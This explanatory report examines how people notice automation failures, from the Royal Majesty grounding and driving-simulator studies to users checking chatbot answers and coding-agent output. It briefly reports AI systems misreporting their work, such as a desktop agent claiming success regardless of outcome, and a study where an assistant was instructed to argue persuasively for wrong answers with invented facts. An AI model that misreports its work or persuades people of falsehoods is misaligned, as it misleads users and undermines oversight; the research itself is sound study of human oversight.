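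The receiver did signal the change, with a one-second chirp like a wristwatch alarm. For the remaining 33 hours, it also displayed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The letters were very small, and the screen, about three inches high, was in the chart room behind the main console. Officers at the console probably could not have heard the chirp or seen the letters.

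But about once an hour, an officer left the console to read the ship's position off that same GPS receiver and mark it on a paper chart. The officers all knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen both before, yet they all testified that they had not noticed the letters during the voyage. The crew noticed them immediately after the grounding. The NTSB's explanation is that the officers read the coordinates and paid no attention to the letters.

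The autopilot also received a signal that the GPS receiver had lost its satellites. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the marine electronics association explains why the autopilot did not respond to it. Raytheon's receiver marked its position data as invalid whenever it lacked satellites, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to check that mark. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver with a problem to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. The autopilot therefore accepted the estimates as satellite positions, and the console looked the same as before. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

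The autopilot had an alarm that should have caught the problem anyway. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position, compared it with the GPS position, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm could not go off. Asking an assistant "Are you sure you booked Friday?" has a similar weakness if the assistant answers from the same conversation without checking the railway's records.

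The officers had some reason to rely on this alarm, because short GPS dropouts on earlier voyages had usually set it off. They probably took its silence to mean that the GPS was working. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, in which people stop reading the main indicator and wait for the alarm meant to back it up. It is closely related to complacency, the reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked.

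Several checks did not depend on the GPS, and any of them could have exposed the error.

| Independent check | What it could have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system | The ship's true position | The officers plotted only GPS positions |
| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was still at zero, the harbour setting |
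| Buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane | That the ship was not in the lane | The chief officer mistook another buoy's radar echo for it |
| Next buoy in the lane | The same | The second officer did not see it, but told the captain he had |
| Radar at 12-mile range | Nantucket Island | The radar in use was at 6-mile range |
| Lookouts | Red lights on the island, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |

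The second officer explained that he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The captain came to the bridge repeatedly that evening and compared the positions on the paper chart with the map on the radar screen. They agreed, but both came from the GPS, so they would almost certainly have agreed even if the GPS was wrong.

The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and found a difference of about a mile. This testimony is harder to interpret, because the ship must have been many miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

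The NTSB calls the accident a "silent" failure. Strictly speaking, only the console was silent, since the receiver displayed a correct warning for 33 hours. A software company can likewise say truthfully that its product shows which mode it is in, even when nothing appears where people are looking.

### The hidden modes of a chat assistant

A chat window can look the same in many different states, at least five of which change the response a user gets to the same message. One depends on the assistant's context, which is the text the model can use when it writes a reply.

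| State of the assistant | What it could mean for the traveller |
|---|---|
| Which model answers | A weaker model overlooks a fare condition that a stronger one would have caught |
| Whether it searched or recalled | The time of the last train comes from today's timetable, or from training data that is a year old |
| Which files it can still read | Its summary of her employer's travel rules omits a document it can no longer open |
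| What has dropped out of its context | It recommends a station with stairs, though she said at the start that she uses a wheelchair |
| Whether it may act or only suggest | She believes she has a ticket and has only a proposal |

Some assistants show some of these states, for instance by adding links after a web search. The model's context is probably the hardest to track, because earlier messages may still be on the user's screen after the model has stopped receiving them. The user then has even fewer cues than the pilots who lost their glideslope.

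Professionals also confuse acting with suggesting. In the simulator, five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to activate the mode needed to reach a new target they had entered, so the aircraft did not respond as they expected. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each, which suggests that practice helps when the modes stay the same.

The company that runs a chat assistant can change its modes at any time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router, a program that chooses between a faster model and a slower reasoning model. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman said that the router had been broken for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent as a result. In September, after users complained of a change in the replies, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing a system that could pass emotionally sensitive messages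 to a different model from the one the user had selected. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked, which helps only users who already suspect a switch.

Anthropic has published a more detailed account of a later case involving Claude Code, its programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarises how three unrelated changes led to the complaints.

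Anthropic made the first change on 4 March 2026, lowering Claude Code's default reasoning level from "high" to "medium" because some users were waiting too long for replies. In its own tests, the medium setting had performed only slightly worse on most tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

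On 26 March, Anthropic made Claude Code discard its older reasoning when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. This was supposed to happen once per return, but a bug made it happen at every turn for the rest of the session. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage saying that this "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to make replies less wordy, which it withdrew on 20 April after finding that it hurt the quality of the code.

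Users discovered these changes as pilots do, from odd behaviour. They were right that something had changed, but an individual user could hardly have worked out what. Each change affected different people at different times, so the complaints did not match. Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March and at first had difficulty telling them apart from normal variation in feedback. Neither its employees' use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. The changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days.

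Establishing what had happened took complaints from many users and a company that investigated and published the results. Like Wu's 22 incidents, the published cases can't show how often users notice a problem, but they suggest that a lone user who thinks "it seems worse today" has little means of checking.

### Showing the state or announcing the change

An obvious remedy is to display the mode permanently, for example with a line above the chat that reads "Fast model · no web search · can suggest, cannot buy". The user can then check the mode at any time, including when she returns after lunch and has forgotten which one she left on. The Royal Majesty's chirp was over in a second, but an officer who came on duty the next day could still have read the letters. A permanent display may also teach people how the system works. Sarter and Woods argue that pilots kept their mistaken ideas about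 the automation partly because it gave them so little feedback.

However, a mode display is only as reliable as the source of its information. A label reading "reasoning: medium" would have been useful to Claude Code's users in March 2026. But a label for the discarded reasoning might have been wrong. If it reported the software's intended behavior, it would have shown one deletion while the bug caused many. The console on the Royal Majesty misled its officers in this way. A mode display provides independent evidence only if it measures the actual state, such as which model produced the reply or which files the assistant opened for it.

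People must also read the mode label, and the Royal Majesty case is strong evidence that they may not. A large label on the console might have worked better than tiny letters in the wrong room, but the officers stood in front of those letters every hour specifically to read that screen. Once a label has shown the same thing for months, people have little reason to check it again.

A system can instead announce its changes. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are usually busy. The NTSB recommended that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. It concluded that such an alarm would have alerted the officers to the antenna problem shortly after they left Bermuda.

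This is a judgement about one accident, and the experimental evidence was thin. Sarter and Woods wrote in 1993 that researchers had barely begun to study the question. The closest comparison comes from the Royal Majesty's earlier voyages. When GPS dropouts set off the loud position alarm, the officers responded, and they had worked out the best order in which to press the buttons by trial and error. On the accident voyage, small letters signalled the same kind of receiver fault, and the officers didn't respond. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier dropouts also made the map on the radar screen jump around.

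Announcements interrupt users in a way that labels don't. Woods and Sarter's collection of complaints about cockpit automation includes "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." An assistant that chooses a model separately for every message could change state dozens of times in one conversation, and a user who had to dismiss a notice each time would soon stop reading them. Announcements can also fail to appear, and users who have come to depend on them will take silence to mean that nothing has changed, as the ship's officers apparently did.

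The sensible compromise is to announce only the changes that affect what users can rely on, and to show the rest in a display they can consult. The announcement belongs in the reply, where they are already reading. For example, the assistant should interrupt to say "I can no longer open the fare conditions you uploaded", but not to report a switch between two models that handle train times equally well. None of these studies tested this division on users of chat assistants, so it rests on the analogy with cockpits and ships.

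Designers can also remove some modes, and Sarter and Woods list fewer and simpler modes among their remedies. Raskin favoured quasimodes, which last only as long as the user actively maintains them. The Shift key, for example, produces capitals only while a finger holds it down, so nobody forgets that it is on. Permission to spend money could work similarly. If the traveller authorises the assistant to buy one ticket and the permission then expires, she does not have to remember next week whether the assistant can still use her card. This works only for states that the user sets herself, which excludes whether her first message is still in the assistant's context.

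## Detection latency: how long people take to notice a failure of automation

The crews of the Bangalore airliner and the Royal Majesty discovered what state their automation was in too late to prevent an accident.

Detection latency is the time between a failure and the moment the user notices it. With an AI agent, it can also be measured in turns or actions, because an agent may take many actions in one minute and none for the rest of the day.

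### Noticing, responding and restoring control

After a user notices a failure, she still needs time to decide what to do and start doing it. This is her response time, and the correction itself may take even longer. A traveller might spot the wrong date on her ticket at a glance, spend ten minutes finding the railway's exchange page, and wait a day for the new ticket.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) divides a driver's reaction into the time needed to perceive a hazard, recognise it, choose an action and carry it out. Cars that steer themselves add another delay, because the driver may first have to put their hands back on the wheel. In a simulator, the researchers had such a car cross into the oncoming lane on a bend, as they had seen real cars do. None of the 32 drivers kept it in its lane. Their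 steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, while accident investigators expect 0.6 to 1.2 seconds from a surprised driver who is already steering.

A second scenario shows that detecting a failure quickly is of little use to someone who then does the wrong thing. The car's emergency brake came on for no reason. Detection is very unlikely to have been the difficulty, because a driver feels the car braking. But 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override the brake by pressing the accelerator, even though half of the group had received the kind of explanation found in a car's manual.

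Most published reaction times for automated cars are measured from the moment the car asks the driver to take over, so they don't include detection latency. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a minority of drivers usually take much longer than the rest. In a silent failure the car makes no request, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided before starting to respond.

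A takeover request can also come too late to be of much use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars alerted the driver, on average, about half a second before leaving their lane. A manufacturer's statement that a car "warns the driver" is therefore of little use unless it includes how early the warning comes.

### Watching a machine that usually works

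The best-known laboratory evidence comes from an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) on people who supervise automation while doing other work. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Twenty-four adults worked on a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, while software monitored four gauges for faults. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, the failure was silent because the green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice that the pointer had shifted and press a key.

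Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group, the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for some participants and nine for others. For the other group, it alternated between catching 14 and nine from one block to the next.

The group with varying reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the faults that the software missed. The group with constant reliability kept missing most of them, or at least caught them at a rate the researchers call low. The two groups had been about equally good at watching the gauges by hand, and the difference between them was not statistically significant in the first block of automation. According to Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes.

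For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a total breakdown. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. People who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was, so boredom with the gauges is a poor explanation for the missed failures. People had trouble when they also had something else to do, as nearly everyone who uses an AI agent does.

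Faults in this experiment disappeared after ten seconds, so a miss means that the participant's detection latency was longer than that. Participants who responded were about equally fast in both groups. Constant reliability seems to have made people more likely to miss a fault without slowing those who caught it.

Even the more reliable software missed one fault in eight, far more than people would accept in a cockpit or from an assistant that books trains. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested a rarer event, a single failure in a 30-minute session. More participants noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten, both in a simple monitoring task and in a complex one combined with other work. Participants who had only the complex task did equally well early and late. A user whose assistant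 has worked all month is in a similar position to participants whose failure came late, but has had longer to become complacent.

### Whether complacency is a mistake

Researchers call this reduced monitoring "complacency". In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They connect it to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They argue that both problems depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

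"Complacency" may be an unfair word for this, because a person with three tasks has to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect the task that mostly takes care of itself. Participants in the gauge experiment had instructions to focus on the joystick and the fuel, though also to catch whatever the automation missed. They would have had to look at the gauges at least 60 times in each block to be sure of seeing every ten-second fault. With the more reliable software, they would have found two faults per block that the software had missed.

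This is a good objection, but it does not account for everything in the experiment. The less reliable software missed seven faults per block, so looking at the gauges should have paid off much more often. Participants who had it at a constant level did not detect significantly more of its failures than those with the better software. More tellingly, the varying-reliability group caught far more faults while doing just as well with the joystick and the fuel. If extra monitoring had no measurable cost, the constant-reliability group was probably monitoring too little, even by the standard of a sensible division of attention. (Each subgroup was small, so a real difference between the two constant levels could have gone unseen.)

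These results suggest that people are not very good at adjusting how closely they monitor automation to the number of errors it makes. They don't show that leaving a ticket unopened is irrational, because the participants lost nothing outside the laboratory when they missed a fault.

### A car that drifts without an alert

The gauge experiments show whether people notice a fault within a fixed time, but less about how latency changes with the type of failure. The most careful study of that question is *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020).

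Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car as it steered itself round a bend at about 18 miles an hour. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the steering, phasing it in over half a second to avoid a jolt that would reveal it. The car then drifted towards the edge of the road without any alert. Participants had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over, then keep the car on the road.

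Mole and colleagues rated each failure by how soon the car would leave its lane if the driver did nothing. Across the 28 failure conditions, this time ranged from 2.23 to 19.51 seconds. Four conditions appeared six times each, so that the researchers could see how much one person's responses varied. The others appeared once, so that participants could not learn the set.

In half of the trials, participants also did a memory task. They listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two target letters, and at the end reported how many times they had heard each. The task took mental effort but did not require them to look away from the road.

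The main measure was the time to lane crossing at the moment of takeover, which is the number of seconds left before the car would leave its lane. Reaction time alone does not show whether a driver was safe, because a two-second reaction can come well before the car leaves its lane or after it already has.

Without the memory task, the results fitted a simple equation:

average time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available when the failure began

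The table applies this to the four repeated failures. The last column gives the approximate standard deviation for a single driver facing the same failure repeatedly.

| Time available (seconds) | Average time to take over | Average time left | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4.68 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 7.12 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 9.55 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

Drivers took longer to notice milder failures. For every extra second that a gentler drift gave them, they reacted about 0.64 seconds later and kept 0.36 seconds as additional safety margin. Their timing also became less predictable. Most of the variation came from individual drivers reacting differently from trial to trial, so selecting good supervisors would not remove it.

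The memory task left drivers with about a tenth of a second less time when they took over, and it probably made their timing about 10 percent more variable. They also steered less vigorously after taking over. These effects are modest, and the task did not require drivers to look away from the road.

The drivers ran off the road in only 0.25 percent of trials. Mole and colleagues then used their statistical model to predict how new drivers would do, counting an outcome as unsafe if less than half a second remained at takeover. For a failure that would take the car out of its lane in two seconds, they predicted unsafe outcomes 1.3 percent of the time, or 4.4 percent with the memory task. For gentle drifts that would take more than four seconds, they predicted about 0.5 percent, or about 1.5 percent with the memory task.

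Mole and colleagues describe these predictions as a best case, because every trial contained a steering error, there was no traffic, and the participants had little to look at but the road. Other research suggests that people who do not expect a takeover need about a second longer. When they added that second, the model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75 percent of failures in two realistic cases, a bend on a rural road and one on a motorway.

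The jump from a few percent to 75 percent follows from how little time the drivers had left. On the motorway bend, a car that stops turning leaves its lane in 2.7 seconds. According to the equation, the average driver takes over with 1.3 seconds remaining, so a one-second delay leaves only 0.3 seconds. On the rural bend, the average driver has 0.9 seconds remaining, which is less than the delay. A supervisor who looks reliable in a test can therefore still fail most of the time when distracted.

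The participants may also have been slower to notice the drift than they would be on the road, where they might feel it, because the simulator did not move and gave no engine noise. The 75 percent is a projection from 20 young people in a laboratory, and it is better evidence of how sensitive the outcome is to delay than of how often real cars would leave their lanes.

### Error accumulation

People can take almost six seconds to correct a car that is going off course. Mole and colleagues found that drivers took longer to respond to gentle drifts than to sharper ones, but still took over with more time to spare. This pattern falls between reacting after a fixed time, whatever the failure, and reacting when the car reaches a fixed level of danger.

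Error accumulation would produce this pattern. In this account, a person adds up the evidence of an error over time and reacts when the total is large enough, so a large, brief error counts as much as a small, prolonged one.

A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that a car drifts sideways at a steady speed *k*, so that after *t* seconds it is *kt* away from where it should be. The evidence accumulated by then is *kt*²/2. If the driver reacts when the total reaches some threshold *A*, she reacts at

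*t* = √(2*A*/*k*)

A driver whose car drifts at 40 centimetres a second might react after one second, when the car is 40 centimetres off course. If the car drifted at only 10 centimetres a second, she might react after two seconds, when it was 20 centimetres off. She takes twice as long to notice the slower drift but catches it at half the distance. If she reacted only when the car was 40 centimetres off, she would take four seconds.

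It also makes sense that reaction times vary more for mild failures. When a driver's mind wanders, her threshold for noticing a failure may rise slightly, which delays her reaction by a certain percentage. That percentage amounts to more seconds for mild failures because they take longer to notice.

Mole and colleagues offer error accumulation as a possible explanation, but they did not test it against other explanations, and the equation they fitted only describes the responses. They cite earlier work in which drivers whose cruise control silently failed to brake reacted more slowly than people driving by hand. Accumulation models could reproduce this delay by assuming either that evidence builds up more slowly or that drivers ignore the part of it they expect the automation to deal with. Similarly, a traveller who assumes that her assistant is handling a booking may see something slightly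 odd in its message and give it no weight.

### The user's margin

Time to lane crossing has a counterpart for anyone who depends on an automated system. For a driver,

margin = time to lane crossing − reaction time

Here both times start at the failure. For the user of a conversational agent,

margin = time until the harm cannot be undone − (detection latency + time to act)

The user can still recover if the margin is positive, but has noticed or acted too late if it is negative. The argument that users will catch errors depends on their doing so in time, which the margin measures.

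In the Thursday ticket example, with invented times, the assistant buys the ticket at 10 a.m. on Monday. The railway gives refunds until midnight on Wednesday, 62 hours later, and the traveller needs an hour to arrange one.

| When she notices | Detection latency | Time to act | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8 p.m. | 34 hours | 1 hour | 27 hours |
| Wednesday, 11.30 p.m. | 61.5 hours | 1 hour | −0.5 hours |
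| Friday, 8 a.m., on the platform | 94 hours | 1 hour | −33 hours |

She notices on Wednesday night, half an hour before the deadline, but still loses the money because the refund form takes longer than that to complete. A simpler form would let her claim the refund in time, but it would not help the traveller on the platform, whose problem is almost entirely detection latency. If the fare had never been refundable, the first term would be zero.

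When an agent keeps working after a failure, counting actions can be more useful than measuring time. Suppose that after buying the wrong ticket, the assistant adds the trip to her calendar, compares hotels, and pays for a non-refundable room on the wrong night. The third action makes the new harm permanent. If she notices after the first, and the assistant completes one more before she can stop it, her margin is 3 − (1 + 1) = 1 action. That margin may last only a few seconds, which is a problem even for a user who notices immediately.

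### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

The same formula applies to cars and conversations, but detection can take seconds in a car and days in a conversation. The more important difference is in how evidence of the failure appears. A drifting car gives the driver continuous visual evidence, which grows until she reacts or leaves the road. A wrong date on the traveller's ticket doesn't become more noticeable with time. If the assistant has wrongly told her that the fare is refundable, she has no evidence of the error until something contradicts it, most likely the railway refusing her refund. Her detection latency depends on when she checks or when she next receives information that reveals the error.

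When a car's automation fails, the driver can see the motion that endangers her, so more urgent failures are easier to notice. In a conversation, the seriousness of an error has no particular connection to how it looks. If a voice assistant mishears a user's weight and miscalculates an insulin dose, the wrong dose sounds as ordinary as the right one would, and as ordinary as a wrong opening time for a museum.

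*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) put 48 drivers through six silent automation failures each in a simulated city. In three of them the hazard was in plain view, such as a construction zone ahead. In the other three, drivers had to infer it from a clue, such as a parked car that might have a pedestrian behind it. Although the hazard or clue was visible for at least eight seconds, drivers failed to take over in 14.5 percent of the events analysed, and their average lead time was only 1.1 seconds. Lead time was about a second longer with visible hazards than with hidden ones. All the drivers had practised on a silent failure beforehand and knew they were supposed to be watching, so drivers in general would probably do worse.

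A false sentence from a conversational agent is more like the Royal Majesty's navigation error than like a hidden pedestrian, who eventually steps into the road. The ship drifted off course for more than a day, but the officers could not see the error growing because open sea looks much the same 17 miles to the west. Signs that contradicted the ship's assumed position, such as the missing buoy, appeared one at a time, and the officers explained them away or ignored them.

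Some failures in conversation are more like the drifting car. When an assistant's replies gradually move away from what the user wanted, each reply adds a little evidence of the failure, and error accumulation may describe fairly well how many turns the user takes to object. Repeated failures can also become noticeable, as happened with Wu's personal assistant when a digest looked shallow.

Extra time helps a user notice a failure only if she comes across evidence of it during that time. Mole and colleagues' drivers kept about a third of every extra second because they continued to get evidence from the car while they waited. But suppose a traveller has a ticket for Thursday and believes she is travelling on Friday. If the railway extended its refund deadline from midnight on Wednesday to six on Thursday morning, she would gain nothing unless she happened to look at her ticket during the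 night. A reminder on Wednesday afternoon reading "Your train leaves tomorrow" would help her more, because it would contradict her belief while she still had hours to change the ticket.

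## Noticing errors in an AI agent's finished work

Someone who hands a task to an agent often sees only the finished result, so she has to search it for errors, usually without knowing whether there are any.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on this kind of search. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks, such as adding up the charges and refunds on members' accounts. For each task, a coding agent wrote its solution directly into the file. Participants could then read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Each solution had to pass a set of automated checks before they could submit it, and they were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

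The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct. Another had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The remaining one failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants saw the results for their first three solutions before starting the second round.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and in 18 of 35 in the second. Success depended heavily on the defect. Only one of 12 participants caught the defect in a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes, while nine of 12 caught the one in a billing function that ignored refunds. The overall rate of 39 percent is an average over six defects, and a different six could have given a very different rate.

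Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of "oversight". Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they observably did to seek or weigh evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the planted defect.

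Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a silent defect. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79 percent). Average confidence was nearly the same for the defects they caught and the ones they missed (4.30 and 4.12 in the first round). The desktop agent's claims of success were similarly uninformative, since it made them about equally often whether or not it had succeeded.

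Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide to whether they had caught the defect. These ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where they caught it and 3.49 where they missed it. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. However, participants gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

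Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time includes diagnosing and repairing the defect, so it doesn't show that slower checking is better. The difference in typing is more suggestive. Participants who fixed the defect went without typing for 62 percent of the task, compared with 43 percent for those who didn't, and may have been reading and thinking during that time. Recordings of eye movements and heart activity did not reliably distinguish the two groups, so a product could not easily use such sensors to detect that its user had stopped paying attention.

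### Where the checking broke down

Participants rarely failed because they didn't check at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 silent-defect tasks got.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
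| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.)

The biggest drop is between the second and third rows. In 23 tasks, participants checked only in a generic way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. One participant said they had run the test cases and the compulsory checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

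The billing function handled charges and cancellations properly but ignored refunds, so rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect. A sensible test of a cancelled charge would also pass. To expose the defect by testing, the participant had to enter something like a £40 charge and a £40 refund and notice that the balance was £40 instead of zero. Another participant, working on a function meant to merge tags regardless of capital letters, noticed that the supplied example never tested capitals, tried them, and found that the code failed.

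Whether a failure leaves a perceptible sign can therefore depend on the user. Anyone able to read the code could have seen the defect there, but most participants had to guess what might be wrong and run the right test before they could see it.

Participants usually recognised a defect when their own test exposed it. But in five of the 35 tasks where a test exposed the defect, the participant looked at the output and did not realise what it meant. In four more, the participant understood the problem but failed to fix it.

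The improvement in the second round fits this account. Participants did extra checking in 92 percent of tasks in both rounds, but the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 percent. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better.

They had also just learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". Few people get such feedback on their last three uses of an assistant, so the first-round rate of 28 percent is probably closer to ordinary use. Even that may be too high, because participants knew they were in a study and had been warned about the checks. It could also be too low, because nothing depended on the code. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more.

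### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, one user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment roughly tested how long such alertness lasts. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more closely, and that a single success may undo this. They call the evidence suggestive, which is about right. The 24 tasks in one group came from twelve people, and the 11 in the other came from six. The difference between the groups is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). It remains after adjusting for task difficulty, but only two of the six different tasks appeared in both groups.

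Fading vigilance also doesn't explain the size of the drop. Participants caught 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. If the failure made them more alert and the effect then wore off, their catch rate should have returned to roughly 39 percent, but it fell to 9. The reported totals also differ slightly. A 40 percent catch rate for all 35 tasks after a visible failure implies 14 catches, while the two groups add up to 13. One more catch in the group of 11 tasks would double that group's rate. The safest reading is that a visible failure did not make people better at catching silent defects overall, but may have helped briefly.

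### False answers to everyday questions

Programmers can at least run an agent's code to look for errors, but someone who asks a chatbot a factual question has to compare its answer with what she already knows or check another source.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and half of these answers were wrong. To make checking easy, a button below the answer opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages that participants visited.

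Eighty-two participants consulted non-AI sources for every question, and 63 never did. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether participants checked its answers. Checking seems to have been a habit they already had.

Visiting ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate either. The choice of questions probably explains some of this. Yazan and colleagues chose questions that confuse chatbots because sources conflict, and took the wrong answers from misleading search results, so a participant who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot. Consulting another AI tool predicted higher accuracy overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right.

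Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was wrong or right. Participants agreed with the chatbot more often, even when its answer was false, if they were familiar with the topic or if it used a friendly style with emojis. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about chatbots judged wrong answers more accurately and were not detectably less accurate on right ones.

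An AI assistant can argue people out of what they know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an advisor. In one experiment with 420 students, the last discussion was about each student's most confident correct answer (95 percent confidence on average). The advisor always argued for the wrong answer.

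After four conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time, 48 percent of students who had not been told the correct answers gave up their own correct answer in the final conversation. Among students who had seen the correct answer after each conversation, 21 percent did. Without that feedback, students were no better at resisting an assistant that had always been wrong than one that had always been right.

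Jones and colleagues instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so the 48 percent doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary mistake. Fewer students changed their minds when they saw only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer (17 percent across all the hint conditions, compared with 42 percent for conversations). But a user who doubts an assistant's answer will often ask it to explain, and a fluent defence of a wrong answer may remove a doubt that was correct.

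Access to AI can also prevent doubt from forming. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. With access to AI advice, they almost stopped declining, although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and reported about two and a half times as much confidence. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but it did not restore "I don't know" responses to their earlier level. This matters for detection because people who admit they don't know something, such as the refund rules, have a reason to look it up.

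### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads specialists as well as novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

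When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated images correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Their accuracy fell from 82.3 percent with correct suggestions to 45.5 percent with wrong ones, while inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

AI training, like medical experience, may not be enough to protect physicians from an AI's errors. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course on six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. Some received sound suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx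 puts the gap at 14 percentage points, with the first group scoring 84.9 percent.

The trial doesn't support AI-Rx's conclusion that education can't solve the problem, because every physician in it had taken the course and it cannot show how untrained physicians would have done. The gap also combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice, since nobody worked without ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that is better evidence of the harm alone. Wrong recommendations in that simulation lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline.

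Physicians who use an AI scribe also have to check its finished work. The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the physician then reviews and signs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published figures on how well such reviews catch errors. In one study with planted errors, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both the false statements and the omissions. In another, clinicians found only 50.4 percent of omissions, even though they had the source document beside them.

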